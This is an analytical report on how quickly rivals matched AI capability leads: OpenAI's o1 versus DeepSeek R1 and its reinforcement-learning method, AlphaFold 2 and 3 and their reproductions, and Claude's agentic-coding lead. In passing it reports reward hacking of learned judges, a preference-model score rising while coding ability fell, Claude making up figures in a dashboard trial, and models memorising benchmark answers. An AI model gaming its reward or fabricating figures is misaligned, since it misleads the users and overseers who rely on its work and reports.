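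In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had also published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it would later use for R1, in a paper on a small mathematics model.

OpenAI had probably been working on the method since long before September 2024. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some OpenAI staff saw a project called Q\*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems, as a possible breakthrough. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry. OpenAI also used that name internally for the work behind o1.

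If OpenAI had the core of the method by November 2023, it was 14 months ahead of DeepSeek's R1, compared with 4.3 months by release dates. The 14-month figure is an upper limit, and the real lead was probably well below it. GPT-4 could already solve most school-level problems, so the reports do not show that Q\* had come close to o1-preview's level. DeepSeek was also using reinforcement learning on mathematics by February 2024, before OpenAI's announcement.

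### Who followed, and when

The table uses the developers' own scores. A dash means the developer published no comparable figure. Except where noted, the scores are for one attempt per question, averaged over repeated runs if the developer did more than one.

| Model | Date | Months after o1-preview | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 44.6% | 73.3% |
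| OpenAI, o1 | scores 12 September 2024, release 5 December | 0 (2.8 to release) | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024, scores for the update of 21 January 2025 | 3.2 (4.3 to the update) | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | 77.5% | – |
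| xAI, Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 5.2 | – | 84.6% (most common of 64 answers) |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 | 61.3% | 78.2% |

The lag depends on the test. On the AIME, DeepSeek passed o1-preview in 2.3 months and o1's September score in 4.3 months. On GPQA Diamond, no rival in the table matched o1-preview's score until Google's January update, and R1 fell slightly short of it. Grok 3 was the first to pass o1 on that test, after 5.2 months. Grok 3's score was based on a vote among 64 answers, but it was still higher than the 78.0% o1 got by the same measure. Five rivals had reasoning models within six months.

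Small differences on the AIME mean little, because the 2024 contest had only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues found R1 level with the December version of o1 on the AIME, with R1 at 79.8% and o1 at 79.2%. They also tested both models on contest problems from 2025, which appeared too late to be in the training data. R1 solved 11.3 of 15 on average and o1 solved 12.0.

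R1 was further behind on tests of knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, it scored 30.1% against o1's 47.0%. The gap was similar between the companies' ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 (24.9%) and GPT-4o (38.2%). Both gaps would be expected if DeepSeek had caught up in reasoning training but was still behind in pretraining, where a model learns most of its facts.

OpenAI had already demonstrated its next model, o3, a month before R1 matched o1. It announced o3 on 20 December 2024, with a score of 96.7% on the AIME, but did not release the full model to customers until April 2025.

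### Academic attempts to reconstruct o1

Qin and colleagues, a group based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, started work when o1 came out and published their first report in October 2024. They wanted to work out how o1 had been made and to record their failures as well as their successes, but they did not expect to match the model.

They began with the chains of thought that OpenAI had printed, counting words and lines and asking two doctoral students in mathematics to map the reasoning. Harder problems had longer chains. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" marked the places where the model checked itself or changed direction. The group concluded that it needed training examples containing mistakes, doubts and corrections, and it tried or considered four ways of getting them:

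- searching a tree of possible reasoning steps, with a reward model to judge each step, and then writing the dead ends and the successful path out as one text
- letting a model choose at each point whether to continue, reflect, go back or stop
- having one model reason while a second criticised it
- recording the full thought process of people solving problems, including their mistakes

Most of the effort went into trees and step-level rewards. A small model trained on 327 of the resulting examples scored about 8 points higher on a mathematics test than one trained only on direct solutions, but it was still far weaker than o1.

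In hindsight, the group had read the printed chains correctly but was wrong about where they came from. All four approaches assume that somebody has to construct good long chains of thought for the model to imitate. DeepSeek later found that a strong model would produce such chains by itself if training rewarded only right answers in the right format. DeepSeek had also tried step-level rewards and tree search, and the first version of its paper reports that both failed. Step-level rewards failed because it is hard to define a step and to judge whether one is correct, and tree search failed because there are far too many possible next steps in text.

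The Shanghai group then found a much quicker way to get good scores, described in its second report, *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The group collected tens of thousands of long solutions from OpenAI's o1 models and trained an open-weight model from Alibaba on them. This was in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The trained model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, one more than o1-preview solved in the group's test. OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, o1-mini, solved 21.

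They were not pleased with this success, and write that undisclosed copying was already widespread among groups that claimed to have replicated o1, and that a model trained this way is limited by the model it learns from. Their result matters for dating the lead because it means that, even in November 2024, a score near o1-preview's was not evidence that a team had worked out OpenAI's method. It also shows that hiding the raw chains of thought had not prevented copying.

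### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek described its method in the January 2025 paper and in a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* that September. It trained two models: R1-Zero, an experiment in applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and R1, the product.

DeepSeek started from its base model, V3-Base, and collected tens of thousands of problems with answers that a program can check, including 26,000 in mathematics and others in programming, science and logic. For a mathematics problem, the program compared the model's final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the code on test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily check them. A second reward, for format, encouraged the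 model to put its reasoning between two markers before answering.

No person or model judged the reasoning itself. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the judge because a model in training tends to find and exploit flaws in such a judge, which researchers call reward hacking.

The algorithm that turns these rewards into changes in the model is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the current model writes a group of $G$ answers, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ measures how much better it is than the rest of its group:

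$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of $0.75 / 0.43 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong answer has $-0.25 / 0.43 \approx -0.58$. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If three of the four answers were right, each of those would have an advantage of 0.58, and the wrong answer would have $-1.73$. The algorithm therefore reacts most strongly to rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones. If all four answers are right, or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

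The size of each change also needs a limit. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability that the updated model gives to answer $i$, divided by the probability that the old model gave it. GRPO adjusts the model to maximise the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

The clip function keeps $\rho_i$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, so making a good answer more likely beyond that range at once does not increase the objective. The last term penalizes moving too far from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point over the whole run.

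The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a similar clipped objective but needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. This is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later take back what it has written. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory and compute the second network would need. GRPO was probably not essential, however. When DeepSeek compared the two on a small model, PPO did much worse with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. Rivals using another algorithm could therefore have got similar results with more memory and compute.

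In the R1-Zero run, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% for a single attempt, or to 86.7% when scored on its most common answer from many attempts. The first version of the paper gave 71.0% for a single attempt. On the hardest problems in another mathematics set, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

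The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though the reward was not based on length. Words associated with checking, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. Scores and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to about 65,000 tokens.

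DeepSeek describes this as the model developing its own reasoning strategies. A more modest description is that reinforcement learning turned occasional habits of the base model into common ones. DeepSeek's paper supports this reading. It reports that the pretraining text contained a large amount of written-out reasoning, and it concludes that pretrained models already have considerable potential for reasoning. Either way, to repeat the result, a rival needed a strong base model, hard problems with checkable answers, and enough compute to generate millions of attempts.

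### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, and it was poor at writing and at following instructions. DeepSeek then went back to the base model and trained R1 from it in four stages. IF-Eval, in the last column, tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% | 46.6% |
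| After stage 1 | trained the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| After stage 2 | reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| After stage 3 | trained the base model on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| R1 | reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 83.3% |

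For stage 1, DeepSeek took R1-Zero's correct solutions and had people and its V3 model rewrite them in a more natural style. For stage 3, it had the stage 2 model attempt each problem several times and kept the correct answers. It also used the 800,000 stage 3 examples to train several smaller models from Alibaba and Meta.

Neural networks trained on human preferences judged answers only in the last stage, for the final 400 of its 1,700 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that strict checks come first because the new reasoning skill is fragile at the start, and that preference judgements are safe only once the skill is established. DeepSeek had seen the risk in one run, where the score from its preference model kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests.

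The later stages added less than two points to R1-Zero's AIME score. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored lower than R1-Zero, at 71.5% against 75.8%. R1-Zero had passed o1-preview on that test as well, and DeepSeek released R1-Zero on the same day as R1. Nearly all the new reasoning ability came from the simplest part of the procedure, and the later stages mostly made the model suitable for customers.

### Cost and compute

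DeepSeek ran the R1-Zero training on 512 of NVIDIA's H800 chips for about 198 hours, and the later reinforcement learning on the same chips for about 80 hours. Preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to 147,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $294,000.

This figure became famous, but it covers only the final runs for reasoning, on top of a base model that had cost roughly $6 million, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek R1 is now a peer-reviewed AI model*. It leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. The reasoning stage cost about a twentieth as much as the base model, which fits Amodei's observation that developers were still spending little on that stage.

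The total training compute was modest too. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula $C \approx 6ND$ gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for pretraining. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates R1's total at $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. It gives $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for o1, which it calls a speculative guess, assuming that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute on the later stages. If these estimates are right, DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics with about a tenth of the compute.

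Even if the guess for o1's compute is wrong by a factor of two or three, o1's lead passes both parts of the test for a lead that comes from a method. First, a developer with similar compute but without the method did not match o1. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used nearly as much compute as the guess for o1, solved 23.3% of the AIME problems when DeepSeek tested it, about half of o1-preview's score. Second, DeepSeek used the method to match o1 with much less compute. The evidence for this second part is slightly weaker, because DeepSeek also had efficiency gains of its own in V3 and trained it later than OpenAI trained GPT-4o. Those gains help explain why DeepSeek needed so little compute, but V3 without the reasoning stages scored far below o1.

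### Did DeepSeek find the method or copy the model?

OpenAI gave two accounts of R1. Mark Chen, who led its research, congratulated DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 and wrote that it had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. At about the same time, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. Bloomberg reported that in the autumn of 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had seen people extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, and believed those people were linked to DeepSeek. OpenAI has not published its evidence.

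DeepSeek stated in documents released with the *Nature* paper that R1's success did not depend on the output of rival models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In a more detailed statement, DeepSeek says it pretrained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly, but says it did not deliberately include such answers in the last phase of pretraining.

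These web pages could not have contained o1's way of reasoning, because V3-Base's training text ends in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out. The answers in them came from ordinary models such as GPT-4, which were poor at AIME problems. Those answers may still have made V3 a better base model.

Deliberate copying in the autumn could have contributed to R1's performance, but R1's scores are some evidence against it as the main explanation. Until December 2024, the only o1 models DeepSeek could have copied were o1-preview and o1-mini. DeepSeek lists o1-mini at 63.6% on the AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1. If Huang and colleagues are right that a copy is limited by its teacher, imitating those two models would not have been enough to reach R1's score. The full o1 was available for about six weeks before R1's release, so some copying late in the project was possible. DeepSeek could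 also have used OpenAI's outputs to get the model started and then improved it by reinforcement learning.

R1-Zero is the best evidence for independent rediscovery because, by DeepSeek's account, it had no teacher. The model generated its own attempts and a program checked the answers. Outsiders cannot confirm what was in DeepSeek's data, since it released the models but only samples of the data, but they can try the training method themselves. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reviewed the *Nature* paper and judged from other groups' attempts that the method probably works well enough without OpenAI's examples. Another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve its algorithms.

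Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 supports the same conclusion. Moonshot published it on the same day as R1, and its paper describes a similarly simple approach without tree search or step-level rewards. Two companies had arrived at the same simplification within four months of o1, and neither could have read the other's paper first, though they may have heard the same rumours.

The two accounts are also compatible. Chen was writing about ideas and the company's complaint was about data, so DeepSeek could have worked out the method independently and still used some of OpenAI's outputs. There is good evidence that it worked out the method independently, while its use of OpenAI's outputs remains an allegation that fits some of the facts. Even if the allegation is true, it probably explains the smaller part of R1's ability in mathematics. Under either account, R1 was not fully independent of o1, because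 DeepSeek knew from September 2024 that large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning would work.

### Where the months went

The final training of R1-Zero and R1 took less than two weeks of the 130 days between o1-preview and R1. It used 512 chips, a quarter of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3, so the company did not have to wait for chips. DeepSeek spent the rest of the time choosing a method, testing it on a 30-billion-parameter model, collecting problems to train on and finishing the base model.

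The base model may well have been the slowest part of DeepSeek's work on R1. When DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview in November, it said that the model's smaller base limited what long chains of thought could achieve. V3 came out only on 26 December, and according to its report, DeepSeek had used an earlier model from the R1 series to generate some of V3's later training data. DeepSeek evidently had a working reasoning method by then and was combining it with a stronger base. If the base model was the slowest part, the 4.3 months overstate how long DeepSeek took to work out what OpenAI had done, and the 2.3 months to R1-Lite-Preview are a better upper limit.

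The only evidence of how quickly Anthropic worked out the method is hearsay. Epoch AI says in a note that it heard Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, and it finds this plausible. Anthropic has not confirmed it, and the rumor could have started from a small experiment that reproduced the effect. If it is roughly true, Anthropic spent about a tenth of the 5.4 months between o1's announcement and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release working out the method, and the rest scaling it up, building the product or deciding when to release it.

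## AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3: methods copied where compute was not the obstacle

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind has twice taken a clear lead in predicting the shapes of proteins. It showed AlphaFold 2's results in late 2020 but described the method only in outline. In May 2024 it published AlphaFold 3's method but withheld the code. AlphaFold 2 in particular avoids some of the problems that make o1's lead hard to interpret. Training it took about a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-3, and the protein data were public. Nobody outside DeepMind could run the model until July 2021, so until then rivals could not build a copy by training on its outputs.

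### The problem and the 2020 contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) reports that researchers had done this for about 100,000 proteins, out of billions with known sequences. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence.

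AlphaFold 2 relies mainly on evolutionary evidence. When two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes together with a mutation in the other. Comparing the sequences of related proteins from many species therefore gives hints about which residues lie close together.

Every two years, research groups test their programs in a contest called CASP by predicting the shapes of proteins that experimenters have worked out but not yet made public. In CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2's typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best group. Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, saw the predictions in August, when the entrants were still anonymous. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, he said the group behind AlphaFold 2 was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow".

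### What DeepMind revealed

DeepMind announced its result on 30 November 2020 and outlined the method at the CASP14 conference that week. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list what outsiders learned there:

- AlphaFold 2 started from the aligned sequences themselves. Earlier programs had started from statistics computed from them.
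- It used attention, which can relate residues far apart in the chain, where earlier programs had used convolution, which works mainly on neighbours.
- It had two tracks, one for the sequences and one for the distances between residues, and passed information back and forth between them.
- A final module worked directly on the positions of the atoms, in a way that did not depend on how the protein was turned in space.
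- DeepMind trained all the parts together, by passing the error in the final structure back through the whole network. This is called end-to-end training.

That outline was good, but it lacked the detail needed to reproduce AlphaFold 2. As Epoch AI notes, the exact architecture, the loss functions (the formulas for the error that training reduces) and the training tricks came out only with the AlphaFold 2 paper, on 15 July 2021.

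### How the Baker laboratory built RoseTTAFold

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had come second in CASP14 with trRosetta. After the contest, Minkyung Baek and others in the laboratory tried networks with different combinations of the five features. Their first two-track network did considerably better than trRosetta. They then added a third track, for positions in space, which was not in DeepMind's outline and ran alongside the other two from early on. AlphaFold 2 computes positions only after it has finished processing sequences and distances. The three-track network, RoseTTAFold, clearly beat the two-track one.

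The group posted a preprint describing RoseTTAFold on 14 June 2021, 6.4 months after DeepMind's announcement. The journal version appeared on 15 July, the same day as the AlphaFold 2 paper. RoseTTAFold was already working by 15 May, when the group entered it in a continuous public test. It beat every other server tested on 69 medium and hard proteins.

Counting the lag from announcements again leaves out the time DeepMind had the model before announcing it. DeepMind made its contest predictions with AlphaFold 2 between May and July 2020, so the lag between working systems was at least 10 to 12 months.

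RoseTTAFold did not fully catch up with AlphaFold 2. On the CASP14 proteins, Epoch AI reads average TM-scores of 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2 off the published graph. The TM-score measures how closely the overall predicted shape fits the real one, with 100% for a perfect fit. It therefore took 6.4 months to get close to AlphaFold 2, and the lag was longer if the standard is equal accuracy.

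### How much compute the two models needed

Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP to train AlphaFold 2, which took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's own chips. It estimates $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP for RoseTTAFold, based on four weeks of training on 64 NVIDIA V100 chips at 30% of their peak speed.

The RoseTTAFold estimate could easily be too low. It implies a peak speed of about 30 trillion operations a second, roughly that of a V100 without its special units for matrix arithmetic. With those units the peak is 125 trillion, and the same calculation gives $5.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, about twice AlphaFold 2's total. So it isn't clear which model used more compute. Either way, a university laboratory could get enough chips for a training run about the same size as DeepMind's.

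### Where the missing ten points came from

Baek and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may be due to hardware limits on the size of their models, differences in architecture or loss, or DeepMind's heavier use of its network for each prediction.

The last of these probably explains little. DeepMind had reported using several chips for days on a single protein, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one chip once it had found related sequences. But much of DeepMind's extra computation came from running the network repeatedly on different samples of the aligned sequences, and Jumper and colleagues later found that the model was about as accurate without these repeated runs.

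Hardware is harder to rule out, because the Baker group might have built a larger network if its chips had had more memory. They did not have enough to train on large proteins whole, so the group trained on pieces totalling 260 residues. DeepMind also trained on pieces, of 256 residues at first and 384 in a shorter final stage, so the two groups used pieces of about the same size for most of the training.

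The July paper contained many of the details DeepMind had kept back. One was how AlphaFold 2 updates its table of relations between pairs of residues. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A can't be more than 10 from C. AlphaFold 2 updates each entry using the entries for the other two sides of such triangles, which pushes the table towards distances that can exist in real space.

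Another is the loss function. DeepMind attached a small coordinate frame $T_k$ to each part of the protein and measured, from each frame in turn, how far every atom was from its correct place:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average over } k, i \text{ of } \min\big(d,\ \lVert T_k^{-1}x_i - \hat{T}_k^{-1}\hat{x}_i \rVert\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the predicted position of atom $i$, the hats mark the true structure, and $d$ is a cap that keeps a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the loss. This loss can distinguish a protein from its mirror image, unlike a loss based only on distances between atoms, which are the same in both.

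DeepMind also got more out of the limited data. It trained a first model on known structures, used it to predict about 350,000 others, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new model from scratch on both known and predicted structures. Jumper and colleagues report that this improved accuracy considerably.

The Baker group came close to finding another of AlphaFold 2's tricks, which was to feed the network's output back into it several times. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to work this way, while Baek and colleagues tried feeding predicted structures back into a network they had already trained. Some of the resulting predictions were better, but the network's confidence scores did not reliably indicate which ones. Researchers outside DeepMind could find the basic idea, but how to make it work well was much less obvious.

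DeepMind removed parts of AlphaFold 2 one at a time and found that many of them mattered. *Starting at Go*, an article on the history of the field, describes their contributions as largely adding up to the whole. If so, a rival has to find several separate improvements rather than one, and seeing the system demonstrated helps little with most of them. RoseTTAFold's result fits this well, though nobody has shown which missing details account for the ten-point gap.

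When DeepMind published the AlphaFold 2 paper, it also released a working program, which made its lead much less important to anyone who only wanted predictions. It did not release the training code. *HelixFold* (2022) describes a version that Baidu rebuilt with its own software a year later, partly because that code was unavailable.

### AlphaFold 3 and its copies

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off Isomorphic Labs, predicts how proteins fit with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and possible drugs. It is a diffusion model, so it starts from randomly placed atoms and moves them step by step towards a plausible structure. The paper, published on 8 May 2024, came with a long supplement that described the algorithms. Outsiders could use the model only through a restricted web service, which gave drug companies in particular a good reason to want a copy.

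Baidu released HelixFold3 at the end of August 2024, 3.7 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September, after four months, and a group based mainly at MIT released Boltz-1 in November, after 6.4 months. ByteDance published its report on Protenix in January 2025, after eight months.

Google DeepMind also released its own code in November 2024. *Hallucinations in AlphaFold3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) calls this open-sourcing, but the licence does not allow commercial use, and the trained parameters are still available only from the company (*Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, 2026).

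Boltz-1 is the best documented of the copies. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, say they began by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from the supplement. They then made changes where they thought they could improve it, such as reordering some operations so that one step's results could feed into the next. They also used earlier open work, including about 270,000 predicted structures from OpenFold, an open project that had rebuilt AlphaFold 2.

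AlphaFold 3 took about four times as much computing time to train as Boltz-1, but Wohlwend and colleagues found that the two models performed about equally well on 66 structures from the 2022 CASP contest and 541 newer ones. AlphaFold 3 had slightly higher overall accuracy, probably because it had more training data for RNA and DNA. The models' differences in positioning proteins and drug-like molecules relative to each other were within the margin of error.

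Compute did limit how the group could test its ideas. A full-sized run used too much compute to repeat for every idea, so the group tested its changes on smaller models and could not confirm each one at full size.

### Did the copies match the original?

The copies have done less well in independent tests. *FoldBench*, a May 2025 benchmark of 1,522 structures, found AlphaFold 3 the most accurate on most of its nine tasks. According to SBGrid's *FoldBench* page, the comparison included all four copies.

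The clearest gap was in predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. This is hard because an antibody and its target do not evolve together across species, so the aligned sequences hold few clues about where they touch. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches*, a July 2026 test, also found AlphaFold 3 generally better than Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on antibodies and related immune molecules. Boltz-2, the June 2025 successor to Boltz-1, narrowed the gap, but *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* found it still slightly behind.

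By late 2026, newer open models had overtaken AlphaFold 3 even on antibody complexes. In *Beyond AlphaFold 3*, Ramon, Cheruku and colleagues (2026) ran five models on the same 200 antibody complexes. They scored each prediction from 0 to 1 on DockQ, which measures how closely the predicted contact between the two molecules matches the real one, and counted scores above 0.23 as successes.

| Model | Success rate | Median DockQ |
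|---|---|---|
| OpenDDE | 64.0% | 0.61 |
| Protenix-v2 | 60.5% | 0.52 |
| ESMFold2 | 54.0% | 0.46 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 53.5% | 0.39 |
| ESMFold2-fast | 50.0% | 0.23 |

OpenDDE's advantage over AlphaFold 3 is unlikely to be due to chance. Protenix-v2's advantage is less certain because the difference in success rate is only just statistically significant. Newer training structures can't explain either result, because all five models were trained only on structures released by 30 September 2021.

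The lag behind AlphaFold 3 therefore depends on the task. For complexes in general, Boltz-1 roughly matched it after 6.4 months in its developers' own tests. For antibodies, the lag was more than a year, because AlphaFold 3 still led in May 2025, and at most 30 months, because Ramon and colleagues had published their results by then.

### What publication saved the followers

The Baker group took 6.4 months to get within ten points of AlphaFold 2, working from an outline of the method. The MIT group took just as long to get about level with AlphaFold 3 on its own tests, even though it had the full method. Baidu, the fastest follower with the full method, needed 3.7 months. If Baidu's time is a fair guide to how long it takes to write the code, prepare the data and train the model, secrecy delayed the Baker group by less than three months. Publication seems to have improved followers' accuracy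 more than their speed.

This comparison supports only tentative conclusions because it covers just two models. AlphaFold 3 was more complicated to rebuild, but its followers could start from AlphaFold 2's published method and several years of open software, and more groups were trying. The Baker group also knew from the contest, without needing a published method, that near-experimental accuracy was possible.

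The antibody results show that even a full description of a method can leave out something important. The missing factor may have been AlphaFold 3's longer training, its additional data or implementation details, but the published tests do not separate these.

Isomorphic Labs has since gone back to secrecy. On 10 February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, a drug design system, in a 27-page report. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the report gives benchmark results but little about the architecture or training. Scientific American describes developers of open tools as "left guessing" how to get similar results. They have less information than the Baker group had after CASP14. Isomorphic has also kept the model private, so Ramon and colleagues' comparison nine months later did not include it, and rivals can check whether they have caught up only against the results Isomorphic chose to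 publish.

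## Claude as a coding agent: copying through a model's outputs

Isomorphic Labs does not let outsiders use IsoDDE, but Anthropic sells access to its Claude models. A rival can give Claude millions of tasks and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic's terms forbid this, though it alleges that several companies have done it anyway. Anthropic's lead in agentic coding, built in 2025, is a good case for studying how much of a capability a rival can copy without learning how the leader produced it.

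### What the lead rested on

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project over many steps. It reads files, writes code, runs it, looks at the errors and tries again. The software around the model, known as a harness, gives it tools and instructions and controls what it sees. Anthropic released its harness, Claude Code, for general use in May 2025 and the model Claude Opus 4.5 that November. According to Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, most experts date the start of the agentic era from Opus 4.5 because it was so reliable.

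Test scores hardly show this lead. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship at the time, did better than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's tests, but users didn't find it better to work with. In *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) report that nearly all of SemiAnalysis's engineers used Claude exclusively for coding until April 2026. This is weak evidence because it comes from one firm, and Kan and colleagues joke about the firm's reputation for promoting Claude. But sales also suggest a lead, since SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue in the 15 months after Claude Code's release.

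One of their trials suggests what the engineers liked. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to build a dashboard and supplied an existing one as an example. Claude reproduced the example's home page without being told to, while GPT-5.5 left it out. But GPT-5.5's figures were much more accurate, and Claude made up many of its own. Claude was better at guessing what the user wanted, an ability few benchmarks measure.

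No single published idea or known record-sized training run explains the lead. scaling01 thinks AI progress arguably broke from its trend at Opus 4.5, and that the break was unrelated to model size. Michael Truell, who runs the coding company Cursor, has said that Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT models are similar in size, though he was probably talking about slightly later versions.

Training environments are a more likely source. A coding environment contains a software project, a task and tests that check whether the model succeeded, so a developer can use it for reinforcement learning. Good environments are expensive to make. Kan and colleagues report that Google budgeted more than $100 million in 2025 just for science questions in the style of one well-known exam. The amount Anthropic spent on coding environments isn't public.

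The harness mattered too. Cloutier and colleagues write that Anthropic concentrated on improving it while OpenAI was also pursuing side projects such as a web browser. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed three bugs that had affected nearly all Claude Code users at various times since early March. Several SemiAnalysis engineers had already noticed that Opus 4.6 seemed to be getting worse, so they had mistaken faults in the product for faults in the model.

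The lead therefore came from method, if "method" includes data and engineering as well as ideas. But without a compute figure for Opus 4.5, we can't rule out that a larger training run also contributed.

### How soon rivals matched it

Cloutier and colleagues compared models on four recent tests, which cover work in a terminal, web research, banking tasks and software engineering. They counted the best result any model had reached on each test by August 2026 as 100 and averaged the four relative scores. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, with a score of 56.3. GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI), passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months, with 72.4. K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 with little more than half of the best results on average, so both models were far behind the leading scores by August 2026.

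OpenAI took about as long to satisfy SemiAnalysis's engineers. In April 2026, five months after Opus 4.5, Kan and colleagues wrote that GPT-5.5, released the day before, had reached the frontier. They began switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's products depending on the task. OpenAI built GPT-5.5 on a newly pretrained model, which most Chinese rivals could not have afforded at the same scale. Even with its resources, OpenAI took five months, which is a reason not to read a short lag as a sign of copying.

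By August, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, possibly scored higher on the same tests than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it. The other reason was that developers can raise a model's score by training it in environments that closely resemble a public benchmark, without making it equally good at real work.

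Coding benchmarks have a poor record here. OpenAI paid 93 programmers to screen out unfair tasks for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from public software projects, but stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. It had found that more than half of 138 problems its o3 model kept failing still had unfair tests, and that GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had all memorised some answers. SemiAnalysis chose newer tests partly to limit this problem. It also ran most of them with the same outside software, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves out any advantage Anthropic got from Claude Code.

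### How distillation works

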